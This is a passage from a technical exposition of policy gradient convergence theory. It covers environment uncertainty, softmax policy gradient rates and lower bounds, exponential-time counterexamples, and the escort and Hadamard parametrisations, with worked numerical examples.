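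Uncertainty about the environment is different, because the same policy has a different occupancy measure in each environment. Suppose there are two possible environments, with occupancy measures $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. Each measure on its own ranges over a polytope. The pair must also come from a single policy, so for every state and action

$$\frac{\omega_1(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\omega_1(s,a')}=\frac{\omega_2(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\omega_2(s,a')}.$$

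Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) point out in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* that this constraint makes the set of possible pairs non-convex.

For example, suppose the agent chooses between $a$ and $b$ in a first state and, if it gets there, again in a second state. Choosing $a$ twice gives a reward of 1 in environment A, and choosing $b$ twice gives a reward of 0.8 in environment B. In either environment, a wrong first choice ends the episode with no reward. Suppose we then average the occupancy measures of "always $a$" and "always $b$" in each environment. In environment A, only "always $a$" reaches the second state, so a policy that matches the average must choose $a$ there. In environment B, only "always $b$" reaches it, so the policy must choose $b$ there, and no single stationary policy can match the average in both environments.

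Bad local maxima can then appear. Let the two environments be equally likely, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of choosing $a$ in the first and second states. From the first state the expected value is

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\big(pq+0.8\,(1-p)(1-q)\big).$$

This is $0.4\gamma$ at $p=q=0$ and $0.5\gamma$ at $p=q=1$, but raising either probability slightly from 0 lowers it. With $\gamma=0.9$ and episodes starting equally often in the two states, $p=q=0$ is still a strict local maximum, with 80% of the best policy's value. The trap resembles the earlier one under partial observation, because the unknown environment acts as a hidden part of the state. The mismatch coefficient is no longer the obstacle.

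Wang, Lin and Zhou treat a more general version, in which the agent holds a probability distribution over possible environments and guards against unfavourable ones. For a fixed distribution, they prove convergence only to a stationary point, with an error of order $T^{-1/2}+r^{-1/2}$ after $T$ updates that each use $r$ sampled environments. If the agent keeps collecting data, the distribution concentrates on the true environment and the objective approaches one with hidden convexity. They then prove convergence to the best policy as the amount of data goes to infinity, assuming that the map from parameters to occupancy measures in the true environment has a well-behaved local inverse.

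## Softmax policies, whose optimum lies at infinity

Gradient domination bounds the gap between a policy's value and the best value by the gradient with respect to the action probabilities. Softmax policy gradient methods update logits, and the gradient with respect to the logits can be close to zero even when the policy is poor. Proofs for softmax therefore need a further argument, and the convergence rates they give depend on how small the probability of the best action becomes during training.

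### Why gradient domination does not carry over

The softmax gradient is related to the direct one by

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\partial V^{\pi}(\mu)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}-\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\frac{\partial V^{\pi}(\mu)}{\partial\pi(a'\mid s)}\right).$$

The bracket equals $d^{\pi_\theta}_\mu(s)A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, so this is the softmax formula given earlier. An action with a large advantage raises $G$, the stationarity measure in the gradient domination lemma, however rarely the policy chooses it. Because of the factor $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, the same action raises the softmax gradient only in proportion to its probability. In the earlier one-state example, where the better action has probability 0.01, $G$ is 0.99 while the softmax derivative is only about 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues point out that driving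 the softmax gradient to zero therefore does not satisfy the conditions of their lemma.

As a policy approaches a deterministic one, the softmax gradient approaches zero, because each component contains the product of an action's probability and its advantage. The chosen action's advantage goes to zero, as do the probabilities of the other actions. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and the gradient is close to zero near every one, including the worst.

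The objective usually has no stationary points at finite logits. Suppose that $\mu$ gives every state some weight. Every state is then visited and every action has positive probability, so the gradient can be zero only if every advantage is zero, in which case every policy is optimal. In any other problem the gradient vanishes only in the limit, as logits diverge. With two actions, a probability of 0.99 requires a logit difference of 4.6, and a probability of 0.999999 requires 13.8. Many textbook proofs measure progress by the distance to the optimal parameters, but here that distance is infinite.

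### The sigmoid, solved exactly

The one-state problem with rewards 1 and 0 is simple enough to solve. Hold the worse action's logit at zero, so that the better action's logit $z$ is the only parameter, and let the steps become very small. Gradient ascent then turns into a continuous motion in which $z$ moves at a speed equal to the slope, $dz/dt=p(1-p)$. An update with step size $\eta$ corresponds to $\eta$ units of time. The gap $\delta=1-p$ obeys

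$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=-\,\delta^2(1-\delta)^2 .$$

One factor of $\delta(1-\delta)$ is the speed of $z$, and the other is the derivative of the value with respect to $z$. When the gap is small, the equation is close to $d\delta/dt=-\delta^2$, whose solution falls like $1/t$. Starting from $p=1/2$, the gap is 0.011 after 100 units of time and 0.0001 after 10,000, so shrinking it by another factor of ten takes about ten times as long.

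A bad start is costly for the same reason. The exact solution is

$$e^{z}-e^{-z}+2z=t+\text{constant}.$$

Starting from $z=-10$, where $p=4.5\times10^{-5}$, the policy takes about 22,000 units of time to reach $p=1/2$, and $p$ barely changes for most of that time. It is still only 1.1% 100 units before the policy reaches $p=1/2$, but 200 units later it is 98.9%. Training both logits halves these times, because their difference then moves twice as fast. Under the direct parametrisation, reaching the optimum would take less than one unit of time.

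### Convergence without a rate

In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax gradient ascent with exact gradients still converges to the optimal value. If $\mu$ gives every state positive weight and $\eta\le(1-\gamma)^3/8$, then $V^{(t)}(s)\to V^\star(s)$ for every state $s$, from any starting logits.

The proof is by contradiction. The value never falls in any state and cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the values and Q functions converge to limits $V^{\infty}$ and $Q^{\infty}$. An action $a$ in state $s$ is improving if $Q^\infty(s,a)>V^\infty(s)$, neutral if the two are equal, and losing if $Q^\infty(s,a)<V^\infty(s)$. If no state has an improving action, $V^\infty$ is the optimal value. The proof therefore assumes that some state $s$ has an improving action $a_+$.

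The gradient tends to zero because the objective is smooth. The agent spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of its discounted time in $s$, and the advantages of improving and losing actions there stay away from zero. The probabilities of these actions must therefore tend to zero, leaving all the probability on neutral actions. From some point on, $a_+$ has a positive advantage, so its logit rises at every update. Its probability can tend to zero only if the logit of some neutral action goes to $+\infty$. The gradient's entries in a state add up to zero, so the logits there have a constant sum, and some other logit must go to $-\infty$.

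The contradiction comes from the fact that the advantages in a state, weighted by the action probabilities, always sum to zero:

- The logits of losing actions go to $-\infty$ while the logit of $a_+$ does not fall, so losing actions eventually have negligible probability compared with $a_+$.
- A neutral action that becomes less probable than $a_+$ stays less probable, and its advantage tends to zero, so its contribution to the sum also becomes negligible.
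- The positive contribution of $a_+$ must then be balanced by the remaining neutral actions, which hold nearly all the probability. Their contributions add up to a negative number, so the sum of their logits falls. But that sum has to go to $+\infty$ for the probability of $a_+$ to vanish.

For example, suppose three actions pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy seems to be settling on the second. The best action's advantage is then about 0.1 and the worst action's about $-0.8$. The second action's logit rises only while the worst action is more than one eighth as probable as the best. The worst action's logit keeps falling, so its probability eventually drops below that threshold and the second action's logit starts to fall.

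The argument does not establish when that happens. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the time to converge could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

### Whether every state must be covered

The proof needs $\mu(s)>0$ to conclude that probabilities vanish when the gradient does. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether convergence can fail without this condition. In 2020 Mei and colleagues showed that it can, using a process in which every state leads only to itself. If $\mu(s)=0$ for some state $s$ in this process, the gradient with respect to that state's logits is always zero, so the policy there never changes. Mei and colleagues left the question open for unichain processes, in which the long-run behaviour under any one policy does not depend on the starting state.

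An earlier example suggests why the general answer is not obvious. Every episode started in the first of two states, and the value was $0.9\,pq+0.45\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of going on to the second state and $q$ the probability of acting correctly there. Under the direct parametrisation, gradient ascent from $p=q=0.1$ reaches $p=0$ and stays there. Under softmax, $p$ never reaches zero, so the agent still visits the second state occasionally and $q$ keeps rising. With very small steps, $p$ falls to about 0.0035 by the time $q$ reaches $1/2$. After that, increasing $p$ raises the value, and both probabilities rise towards 1.

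This escape can be purely theoretical. If $q$ starts at 0.01 instead, $p$ has to fall to about $10^{-22}$ before it turns round.

### An inequality that weakens with the policy

Mei and colleagues gave the first convergence rate for softmax policy gradient. The main idea already appears with one state, $\gamma=0$, and a single best action $a^*$. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the best reward and the policy's expected reward. The gradient's entry for $a^*$ is $\pi_\theta(a^*)\,\delta$, and a vector is at least as long as any one of its entries, so

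$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V\big\|\;\ge\;\pi_\theta(a^*)\,\delta .$$

This is a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality. It is a form of gradient domination whose constant is the current probability of the best action, so it weakens as that probability shrinks.

The inequality's dependence on the best action's probability cannot be removed. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards $(5,4,4)$ and the policy $(2\varepsilon,\ \tfrac12-2\varepsilon,\ \tfrac12)$, where the gap is $1-2\varepsilon$ but the gradient has length at most $3\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so does the gradient, while the gap approaches 1, so no fixed constant can replace that probability for every policy. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the gap is 0.998 and the gradient's length is 0.0024, close to the inequality's lower bound of 0.0020.

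For a process with many states, the proof keeps only the gradient entries of the optimal actions $a^*(s)$ and applies the performance difference lemma as before. The result is

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)\big\|\ \ge\ \frac{\min_s\pi_\theta(a^*(s)\mid s)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}}\left(\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)}{d^{\pi_\theta}_\mu(s)}\right)^{-1}\big(V^\star(\rho)-V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\big).$$

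The ratio of visits is the same as in the gradient domination lemma. The new factor is the smallest probability, across all states, that the policy gives to an optimal action.

In the one-state case, a step of $2/5$ gains at least $\|\nabla V\|^2/5$. If $c_t$ is the smallest probability that $a^*$ has had so far, the gap obeys

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-\frac{c_t^2}{5}\,\delta_t^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_t\le\frac{5}{c_t^2\,t}.$$

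On its own this does not prove a $1/t$ rate, because $c_t$ could keep shrinking as training goes on.

### Keeping the best action's probability above zero

To rule that out, Mei and colleagues identify a region of policies in which the best action's logit has the largest derivative. Each update in this region raises that logit the most, so that action's probability cannot fall.

A policy in the region also stays there. This is immediate for any rival action that is no more probable than $a^*$. For a more probable rival $a$, being in the region means that

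$$r(a^*)-r(a)\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac{\pi_\theta(a^*)}{\pi_\theta(a)}\Big)\,\delta .$$

An update reduces $\delta$ and raises the ratio $\pi_\theta(a^*)/\pi_\theta(a)$, so the right-hand side shrinks and the condition still holds.

Every policy that gives $a^*$ a high enough probability is in the region. For three actions whose best reward is 0.1 above the next, 0.94 is enough. By the 2019 theorem, the probability of $a^*$ tends to 1, so the policy enters the region after some finite number of updates $t_0$. Before then the run has only finitely many policies, each with a positive probability for $a^*$. The smallest probability of $a^*$ over the whole run, $c=\inf_t\pi_{\theta_t}(a^*)$, is therefore positive, and the gap is at most $5/(c^2t)$ for every $t$. The published theorem omits the factor of 5, although the lemma used to prove it includes it.

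A uniform starting policy is already in the region, so the probability of $a^*$ never falls below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of actions, and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. With ten actions, 50,000 updates guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, however close the second-best reward is to the best.

A uniform starting policy gives no such protection when there are several states, because the current Q values may favour the wrong action. In the two-state example above, suppose that leaving the first state gives a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.45. Going on is still optimal, because its return can reach 0.9. But under the uniform policy its return is only 0.45, so the first updates make going on less likely.

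### Why the rate cannot be better than 1/t

Near the optimum, the gradient is small whenever the gap is. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the best reward and the second-best, and let $w$ be the total probability of the wrong actions, so that $\delta\ge\Delta w$. The gradient's entry for $a^*$ is at most $\delta$, and the other entries add up to at most $w\le\delta/\Delta$ in absolute value. Hence

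$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V\big\|\le\frac{\sqrt2}{\Delta}\,\delta .$$

By smoothness, an update with a step size of at most 1 increases the value by at most $\tfrac94\|\nabla V\|^2$, which is at most $4.5\,\delta^2/\Delta^2$. Because each increase is at most proportional to $\delta^2$, the gap cannot shrink faster than $1/t$. Mei and colleagues proved that the gap is at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$ once $t$ is large enough. For a general process with a unique optimal action in each state, their lower bound is $(1-\gamma)^5(\Delta^\star)^2/(12t)$, where $\Delta^\star$ is the smallest difference, over all states, between the optimal Q values of the best action and any other action.

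The upper and lower bounds both scale as $1/t$, but their constants are very different, and Mei and colleagues left closing this difference as an open problem. With one state, the long-run behaviour can be worked out directly. For two actions whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the suboptimality gap approaches $1/(2\eta t)$ whatever $\Delta$ is, because a smaller $\Delta$ makes the logits change more slowly but also reduces the loss from each wrong choice, and the two effects cancel. With $K$ actions the limit is $(K-1)/(K\eta t)$. For three actions, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\eta=2/5$, this is about $1.7/t$, while the lower bound is $0.0017/t$ and the upper bound, from a uniform start, is $45/t$.

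Mei and colleagues explain the rate with the Łojasiewicz degree. An objective has degree $\xi$ if

$$\|\nabla f(\theta)\|\ge C(\theta)\,\delta^{\,1-\xi}$$

for some positive $C(\theta)$. With $C(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a^*)$, the softmax objective has degree 0. The gradient shrinks in proportion to the gap, each update gains an amount of order $\delta^2$, and the rate is $1/t$. The degree cannot be positive with this $C$, because the gradient would then have to be much larger than the gap near the optimum, and the upper bound on the gradient rules that out. At degree $1/2$ the gradient shrinks only like $\sqrt\delta$, so each update removes a fixed fraction of the gap and convergence is exponential. Adding entropy raises the degree to $1/2$, at the price of a different optimal policy.

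The lower bound applies only to steps of at most 1, so it does not cover normalised ascent, whose effective step grows as the gradient shrinks.

### A constant that depends on the whole path

The constant $c$ can differ greatly between similar starting points. Mei and colleagues ran softmax gradient ascent with exact gradients on three actions with rewards $(1,\,0.9,\,0.1)$ and a step of $2/5$. Starting from $(0.05,\,0.01,\,0.94)$, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. Starting from $(0.01,\,0.05,\,0.94)$, it moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

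The two starting policies have almost the same value, 0.153 and 0.149. From the better start, the derivative of the value is 0.042 with respect to the best action's logit and 0.007 with respect to the second-best action's. From the worse start, these derivatives are 0.009 and 0.038, so the second-best action's logit grows faster. Once that action has most of the probability, the best action's advantage is only 0.1, and the derivative with respect to its logit is 0.1 times a small probability.

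For a general process, the 2020 theorem uses the step $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ and defines $c$ as the smallest probability of an optimal action in any state at any update. Measured under $\mu$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{16\,|\mathcal S|\,D^2}{c^2(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon}$$

updates, where $D$ is the mismatch coefficient with $\rho=\mu$. This is the bound that hidden convexity gave for projected gradient ascent, with $1/c^2$ in place of $\gamma|\mathcal A|$. In the earlier case with ten states, where the bound for projected ascent was about $3\times10^{10}$ updates, the softmax bound is $6\times10^{10}$ if $c=1/2$ and $1.6\times10^{14}$ if $c=0.01$.

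Unlike $|\mathcal A|$, which is known in advance, $c$ depends on every policy the algorithm passes through. The proof that $c$ is positive uses the 2019 theorem, which gives no bound on $t_0$, so it cannot give a numerical lower bound on $c$. The $1/t$ rate therefore holds for each run with its own constant, and it gives no single bound on the number of updates needed across all processes of a given size.

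The bound can also be pessimistic when $c$ is known, because it applies the smallest probability to every update, while the actual probability stays near that minimum for only part of the run. For the sigmoid started at $p=4.5\times10^{-5}$, the formula $5/(c^2t)$ guarantees a gap of $1/2$ only after about 5 billion updates. With both logits trained at a step of $2/5$, it actually takes about 28,000.

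Cen and Chi say the constant depends on the trajectory and may be very small. They cite Markov decision processes in which softmax policy gradient needs exponentially many updates to reach even a rough solution.

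## How slow softmax policy gradient can be

The $1/t$ guarantee for softmax policies contains a constant that depends on the whole run, and the proof gives no limit on how bad that constant can get. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which it is astronomically bad, although the gradients are exact and the starting policy is uniform. The theorem in their 2022 revision makes these assumptions:

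- Episodes start in every state with equal probability, and the initial policy gives equal probability to every action in a state.
- The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0.96 and 1, and the step size is below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$.
- The number of states is at least $c_3/(1-\gamma)^6$.

For every such $\gamma$ and $|\mathcal S|$ there is a decision process, with rewards between $-1$ and 1 and at most three actions in each state, on which softmax gradient ascent needs at least

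$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average of $V^\star(s)-V^{(t)}(s)$ over all states down to 0.07. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are positive and do not depend on the problem. The exponent on $|\mathcal S|$ itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon, so no polynomial in the number of states and the horizon can bound the number of updates. The condition on $\eta$ covers the step of $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ for which the 2019 and 2020 theorems guarantee convergence.

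### A chain in which each level waits for the ones below

The hard problem is a chain of $H$ levels, with $H$ proportional to the effective horizon. Each level $s\ge3$ has a primary state with three actions:

| Action | Reward now | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | $r_s+\gamma^2q\,\tau_{s-2}$ | The episode ends |
| Gamble | $r_s$ | The agent moves to level $s-2$ with a small probability $q$; otherwise the episode ends |
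| Continue | 0 | The agent moves to level $s-1$ |

Here $r_s=\tfrac12\gamma^{2s/3+5/6}$ and $\tau_s=\tfrac12\gamma^{2s/3}$ are both slightly below 1/2, and $q$ is a small multiple of $1-\gamma$. The agent enters each level through an extra state, which Li and colleagues call the adjoint state. There it can stop for a reward of $\gamma\tau_s$ or go on to the primary state.

Levels 1 and 2 each consist of many identical copies of one state. In each copy, one action gives a reward of almost 1, the other gives a reward of almost $-1$, and the episode then ends. The remaining states, called boosters, each lead to one level and keep the agent's visits to the upper levels at a steady rate.

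Continuing at every level is optimal. It takes the agent down to level 2, where the agent collects the large reward, and its value from primary state $s$ is $\gamma^{2s}$. The chain is short enough that this value is at least 2/3, while stopping or gambling has a value of only about 1/2.

The value of continuing depends on how much the current policy earns at lower levels. At $\gamma=0.99$, stopping at level 3 gives a return of 0.486. Continuing eventually has a value of 0.94, but under the uniform starting policy its value is 0.24, because the copies at level 2 yield nothing on average. It stays below 0.484 until the value of level 2 reaches its threshold, $\tau_2$. Until then, continuing is the worst of the three actions under the current policy, so each update with the exact gradient lowers its logit.

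The proof tracks the crossing time $t_s$, the number of updates until the value of primary state $s$ reaches $\tau_s$. The first two crossing times are of order $|\mathcal S|/\eta$, because the softmax gradient is proportional to a state's share of visits, and each copy at levels 1 and 2 receives a share of only about $(1-\gamma)/|\mathcal S|$. The crossing times never decrease from level 2 upwards, so all of them are at least of this order.

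### Why each delay is a power of an earlier one

While level $s$ waits, the probability of continuing there falls roughly like $1/t$. With only two actions, recovery would take time proportional to the length of the wait. The third action makes recovery much longer, because the policy switches from favouring one of the two poor actions to favouring the other.

Stopping is slightly better than gambling until level $s-2$ reaches its threshold. After that, gambling is slightly better because it sometimes leads to level $s-2$. The difference is only of order $q$, but probability shifts quickly between these two actions because together they have nearly all of it. By the time continuing becomes the best action, its probability is so small that its logit barely changes. Meanwhile, probability moves from stopping to gambling.

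If the logits in a state initially sum to zero, they always do. For example, if the logits of stopping, continuing and gambling are $(2.3,-4.6,2.3)$, continuing has probability 0.0005. If the logit of stopping then falls to $-4.6$, that of gambling must rise to 9.2, and the probability of continuing drops to $10^{-6}$ although its logit has not changed.

In general, let $T=\eta(1-\gamma)^2t_{s-2}$. Li and colleagues prove that the logit of continuing falls to about $-\tfrac12\log T$ or lower. Once the logit of stopping is almost as low, the logit of gambling is about $\log T$, and the probability of continuing is at most about

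$$e^{-\frac12\log T-\log T}=T^{-3/2},$$

up to a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. Recovering from a small probability takes a number of updates proportional to its inverse, as the sigmoid example showed earlier. Hence

$$t_s\ \gtrsim\ \eta^{1/2}(1-\gamma)^2\,t_{s-2}^{\,1.5}.$$

If level 1 takes $10^4$ updates and we ignore the factors in front, level 3 takes $10^6$, level 5 takes $10^9$ and level 7 takes about $3\times10^{13}$. The exponent grows by a factor of 1.5 every two levels, and the number of levels is proportional to the horizon, so the number of updates is doubly exponential in the horizon.

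The primary states are a negligible share of states, so a slow chain alone would hardly affect the average gap. To make the average large, Li and colleagues give the boosters a second action that usually ends the episode with a reward just under 1/2. A booster then has a gap of at least 0.22 while its level is below the threshold. Boosters make up at least 36% of all states, and 90% of them belong to slow levels, so the average gap is at least $0.36\times0.9\times0.22\approx0.071$.

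The theorem does not predict running times for realistically sized problems. Li and colleagues omit the constants as uninformative, but the conditions in their proof force $c_3$ above $10^{37}$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the theorem therefore applies only to processes with more than $10^{49}$ states. The constant $c_2$ is also small, so the exponent on $|\mathcal S|$ doubles only when the effective horizon grows by about 180. The result rules out a polynomial guarantee for softmax gradient ascent in general, and the mechanism it identifies could also occur in much smaller problems.

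### Why the delay is compatible with convergence and exploration

Softmax gradient ascent still converges on the chain, and its gap eventually shrinks like $1/t$. The constant $c$ in the 2020 bound is the smallest probability of an optimal action during the run. It is tiny on the chain, so the bound becomes useful only after an enormous number of updates. The earlier lower bound, $(1-\gamma)^5(\Delta^\star)^2/(12t)$, describes only the end of a run. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Delta^\star=0.5$, it allows a gap as small as $2\times10^{-12}$ after one update.

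Exploration is not the obstacle either, because episodes here can start in any state and the mismatch coefficient is at most $|\mathcal S|$. In the chain that Agarwal and colleagues used to show vanishing gradients, every episode started at one end and the coefficient was infinite. Projected gradient ascent on the action probabilities has a polynomial guarantee on the same problem with the same starting distribution. Value iteration is exact after about 40 sweeps at $\gamma=0.99$, because the chain here has at most 19 levels and each takes two steps.

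Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier choices contributed to a later reward. Softmax ascent trains all levels at once, so the upper levels spend a long time adapting to lower levels whose policies are still poor. *Structure Matters* (2024) uses dynamic policy gradient, which combines softmax gradient ascent with dynamic programming. It trains one decision at a time, using already trained policies for the later decisions. On this example it avoids the exponential delay, and its number of gradient steps is provably at most polynomial in the effective horizon.

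The lower bound does not cover step sizes above $(1-\gamma)^2/5$ or step sizes that adapt during the run. Liu, Li and Wei's 2024 theorem guarantees convergence for any constant step size, but does not show whether a large one would shorten the delay on the chain. Li and colleagues mention adaptive step sizes as a possible remedy.

### The pull of poor deterministic policies

The slow recovery at each level also occurs in problems with a single state. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, call the neighbourhood of a poor deterministic policy a "softmax gravity well". Gradient ascent can move towards such a policy and is slow to leave it.

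The slowness comes from the factor $\pi(a)$ in the gradient. In the earlier problem with rewards 1 and 0, raising the better action's probability from 0.0001 to $1/2$ with a step of 0.4 takes about 12,500 updates. Mei and colleagues prove a general lower bound on such delays. For any step sizes up to 1, there is a starting policy $\pi_1$ from which the gap stays above 90% of $\Delta$, the difference between the best reward and the next, for at least

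$$\frac{C}{\Delta\,\pi_1(a^*)}$$

updates, where $C$ is a positive constant.

The attraction requires a third, worse action. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain how it arises. When the policy almost always chooses a mediocre action, the occasional choice of a worse one pulls the average reward below the mediocre action's reward. The mediocre action then has a positive advantage. Since its probability is near 1, its logit rises at almost the full rate, while the factor $\pi(a^*)$ slows the best action. With rewards $r_1>r_2>r_3$ and a policy close to always choosing the second action, the best action's logit rises faster than the second's only if

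$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(3)}\ \ge\ \frac{r_2-r_3}{2(r_1-r_2)}.$$

For rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the best action must be at least four times as probable as the worst. Raising the second reward to 0.99 increases the required ratio to 44.5. This is why one of the earlier starting points for the three-action problem led to a detour of more than 7,000 updates.

Mei and colleagues also ran exact softmax ascent 20 times on problems with six actions, drawing the rewards and starting policies at random. In some runs the best action had reached a probability of 0.99 after 30,000 updates. The other runs were still near poor deterministic policies and took orders of magnitude longer to reach 0.99.

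Starting from the uniform policy helps in a single-state problem but not on the chain. By the time continuing becomes the best action, the updates have already brought the policy close to a poor deterministic one.

Mei and Osband's remedy, delightful policy gradient, keeps softmax but changes the update. It multiplies each action's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1, which is a sigmoid function of the product of the action's advantage and $-\log\pi(a)$. An improbable action with a negative advantage gets a weight near zero. In the limiting version, the update drops every term with a negative advantage, so the worse actions no longer contribute to it.

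For this version they bound the time until a policy near a poor action $j$ either leaves that neighbourhood or makes the best action as probable as $j$. With $K$ actions and very small steps, the time is at most

$$\frac{4K}{(r_1-r_j)\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(1)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\varepsilon_0=1-\pi_0(j)$. Mei and Osband describe this as a logarithmic escape time, which overstates the gain. The theorem requires $\pi_0(1)\ge\varepsilon_0/K$, so the factor $1/\varepsilon_0$ is at least $1/(K\pi_0(1))$, and the bound still grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the best action's initial probability. The new update removes the attraction, but the factor $\pi(a)$ still slows the exit.

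The limiting version converges to the optimal policy in tabular processes with many states, eventually at a rate of $1/t$. When states share parameters, the method can stop at a suboptimal policy, as Mei and Osband show with an exact counterexample. But in their tests on classifying handwritten digits with a shared neural network, it recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary policy gradient.

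### The escort transform

Changing the parametrisation weakens the factor $\pi(a)$ itself. The escort transform, which Mei and colleagues propose in place of softmax, sets

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{|\theta_{s,a}|^m}{\sum_{a'}|\theta_{s,a'}|^m},\qquad m\ge1.$$

With one state, the derivative of the value is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_a}=\frac{m}{\|\theta\|_m}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\theta_a)\,\pi_\theta(a)^{1-1/m}\,\big(r(a)-V\big),\qquad \|\theta\|_m=\Big(\sum_a|\theta_a|^m\Big)^{1/m}.$$

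The factor $\pi(a)$ has become $\pi(a)^{1-1/m}$. For an action with probability $10^{-4}$, the new factor is 0.01 at $m=2$ and 1 at $m=1$. As $m$ grows, the transform behaves more like softmax. The objective is still not concave, so the proof again uses a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality, now with the larger factor $\pi(a^*)^{1-1/m}$.

For $m=1$ and for $m\ge2$, Mei and colleagues prove that the gap with $K$ actions is at most

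$$\frac{9K^{1/m}}{c^{\,2-2/m}\,t},$$

where $c$ is again the smallest probability of the best action during the run. With ten actions and $c=10^{-4}$, this is about $2.8\times10^5/t$ at $m=2$ and $90/t$ at $m=1$, compared with $5\times10^8/t$ from the softmax bound. The price of a small $m$ is the factor $K^{1/m}$, which rises from 1 towards $K$ as $m$ falls to 1.

For processes with many states, the bound on the gap is

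$$\frac{20\,|\mathcal A|^{2/m}|\mathcal S|\,D^2}{c^{\,2-2/m}(1-\gamma)^6\,t}\cdot\frac{1}{\min_s\mu(s)}.$$

At $m=1$ the unknown $c$ disappears, and the other quantities are known or easy to bound. With a uniform $\mu$, the number of updates is at most of order $|\mathcal A|^2|\mathcal S|^4/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon)$. The exponential lower bound does not apply here because it holds only for softmax. In practice $m=1$ is awkward because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Runs with $m\ge2$ were better behaved in the experiments, but $c$ remains in the bound at those values.

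The guarantees also need step sizes that grow during training. Multiplying all the parameters in a state by the same number does not change the policy, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the parameter vector, and every update makes the vector longer. A step of fixed length then changes the policy less and less, so the theorems use a step size proportional to $\|\theta\|_m^2$.

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, which proposes a different family of parametrisations and pairs it with regularisation, lists this reliance on increasing steps as a limitation, along with the lack of guarantees for sampled gradients. The evidence for noisy gradients is experimental. When Mei and colleagues classified handwritten digits by policy gradient with small random batches, softmax stalled on plateaus and the escort transform with $m=4$ did not. In a grid-world task with exact gradients, a neural network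 and several lesser goals, the escort transform with $m=2$ quickly found the best goal, whereas softmax often stayed on a plateau.

### The Hadamard parametrisation

Liu, Chen and Wei (2023), in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient under Hadamard Parameterization*, remove the need for growing steps at $m=2$ by keeping the parameter vector at length 1. The policy is $\pi(a\mid s)=\theta_{s,a}^2$, where the squares in each state sum to one. The name refers to the Hadamard product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each update takes a gradient step along the surface of the sphere and rescales the result to length 1. In terms of the policy, this gives

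$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(1+h_s A^\pi(s,a)\big)^2}{1+h_s^2\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)A^\pi(s,a')^2},\qquad h_s=\frac{2\eta\,d^\pi_\mu(s)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The policies are exactly those of escort ascent at $m=2$ with steps proportional to $\|\theta_s\|_2^2$, but here $\eta$ is constant.

Softmax multiplies an action's probability by an exponential of $\pi(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)$, so an improbable action changes slowly even when its advantage is large. The Hadamard factor depends on the advantage but not on the probability. In the problem with rewards 1 and 0, each update at $\eta=1/4$ multiplies the better action's probability by about 2.25 while that probability is small. Raising it from 0.0001 to $1/2$ takes 12 updates, compared with about 12,500 for softmax. Near the optimum, each update cuts the worse action's probability to about a quarter, so the gap to the optimal value shrinks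 exponentially.

The general theorem has two parts. Let $\eta=\kappa(1-\gamma)^2/4$ with $0<\kappa<2$, let $\mu_{\min}$ be the smallest probability in $\mu$, and assume that it is positive. From the first update onwards, the gap under $\mu$ is at most

$$\frac{4+\kappa^2}{2\kappa\,\mu_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^4\,\lambda\,k}$$

after $k$ updates, where $\lambda$ is the smallest total probability that the policy gives to optimal actions in any state at any time. After some number $k_0$ of updates, the gap shrinks by at least a fixed factor per update. The factor depends on $\gamma$, $\mu_{\min}$ and the difference in value between optimal and other actions.

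Liu and colleagues point out that the first bound does not depend explicitly on the number of states or actions. With a uniform $\mu$, however, $1/\mu_{\min}^2$ equals $|\mathcal S|^2$. The larger difficulty is that the proof shows $\lambda$ is positive but gives no lower bound for it, as with the constant $c$ for softmax. $\lambda$ also enters $k_0$.

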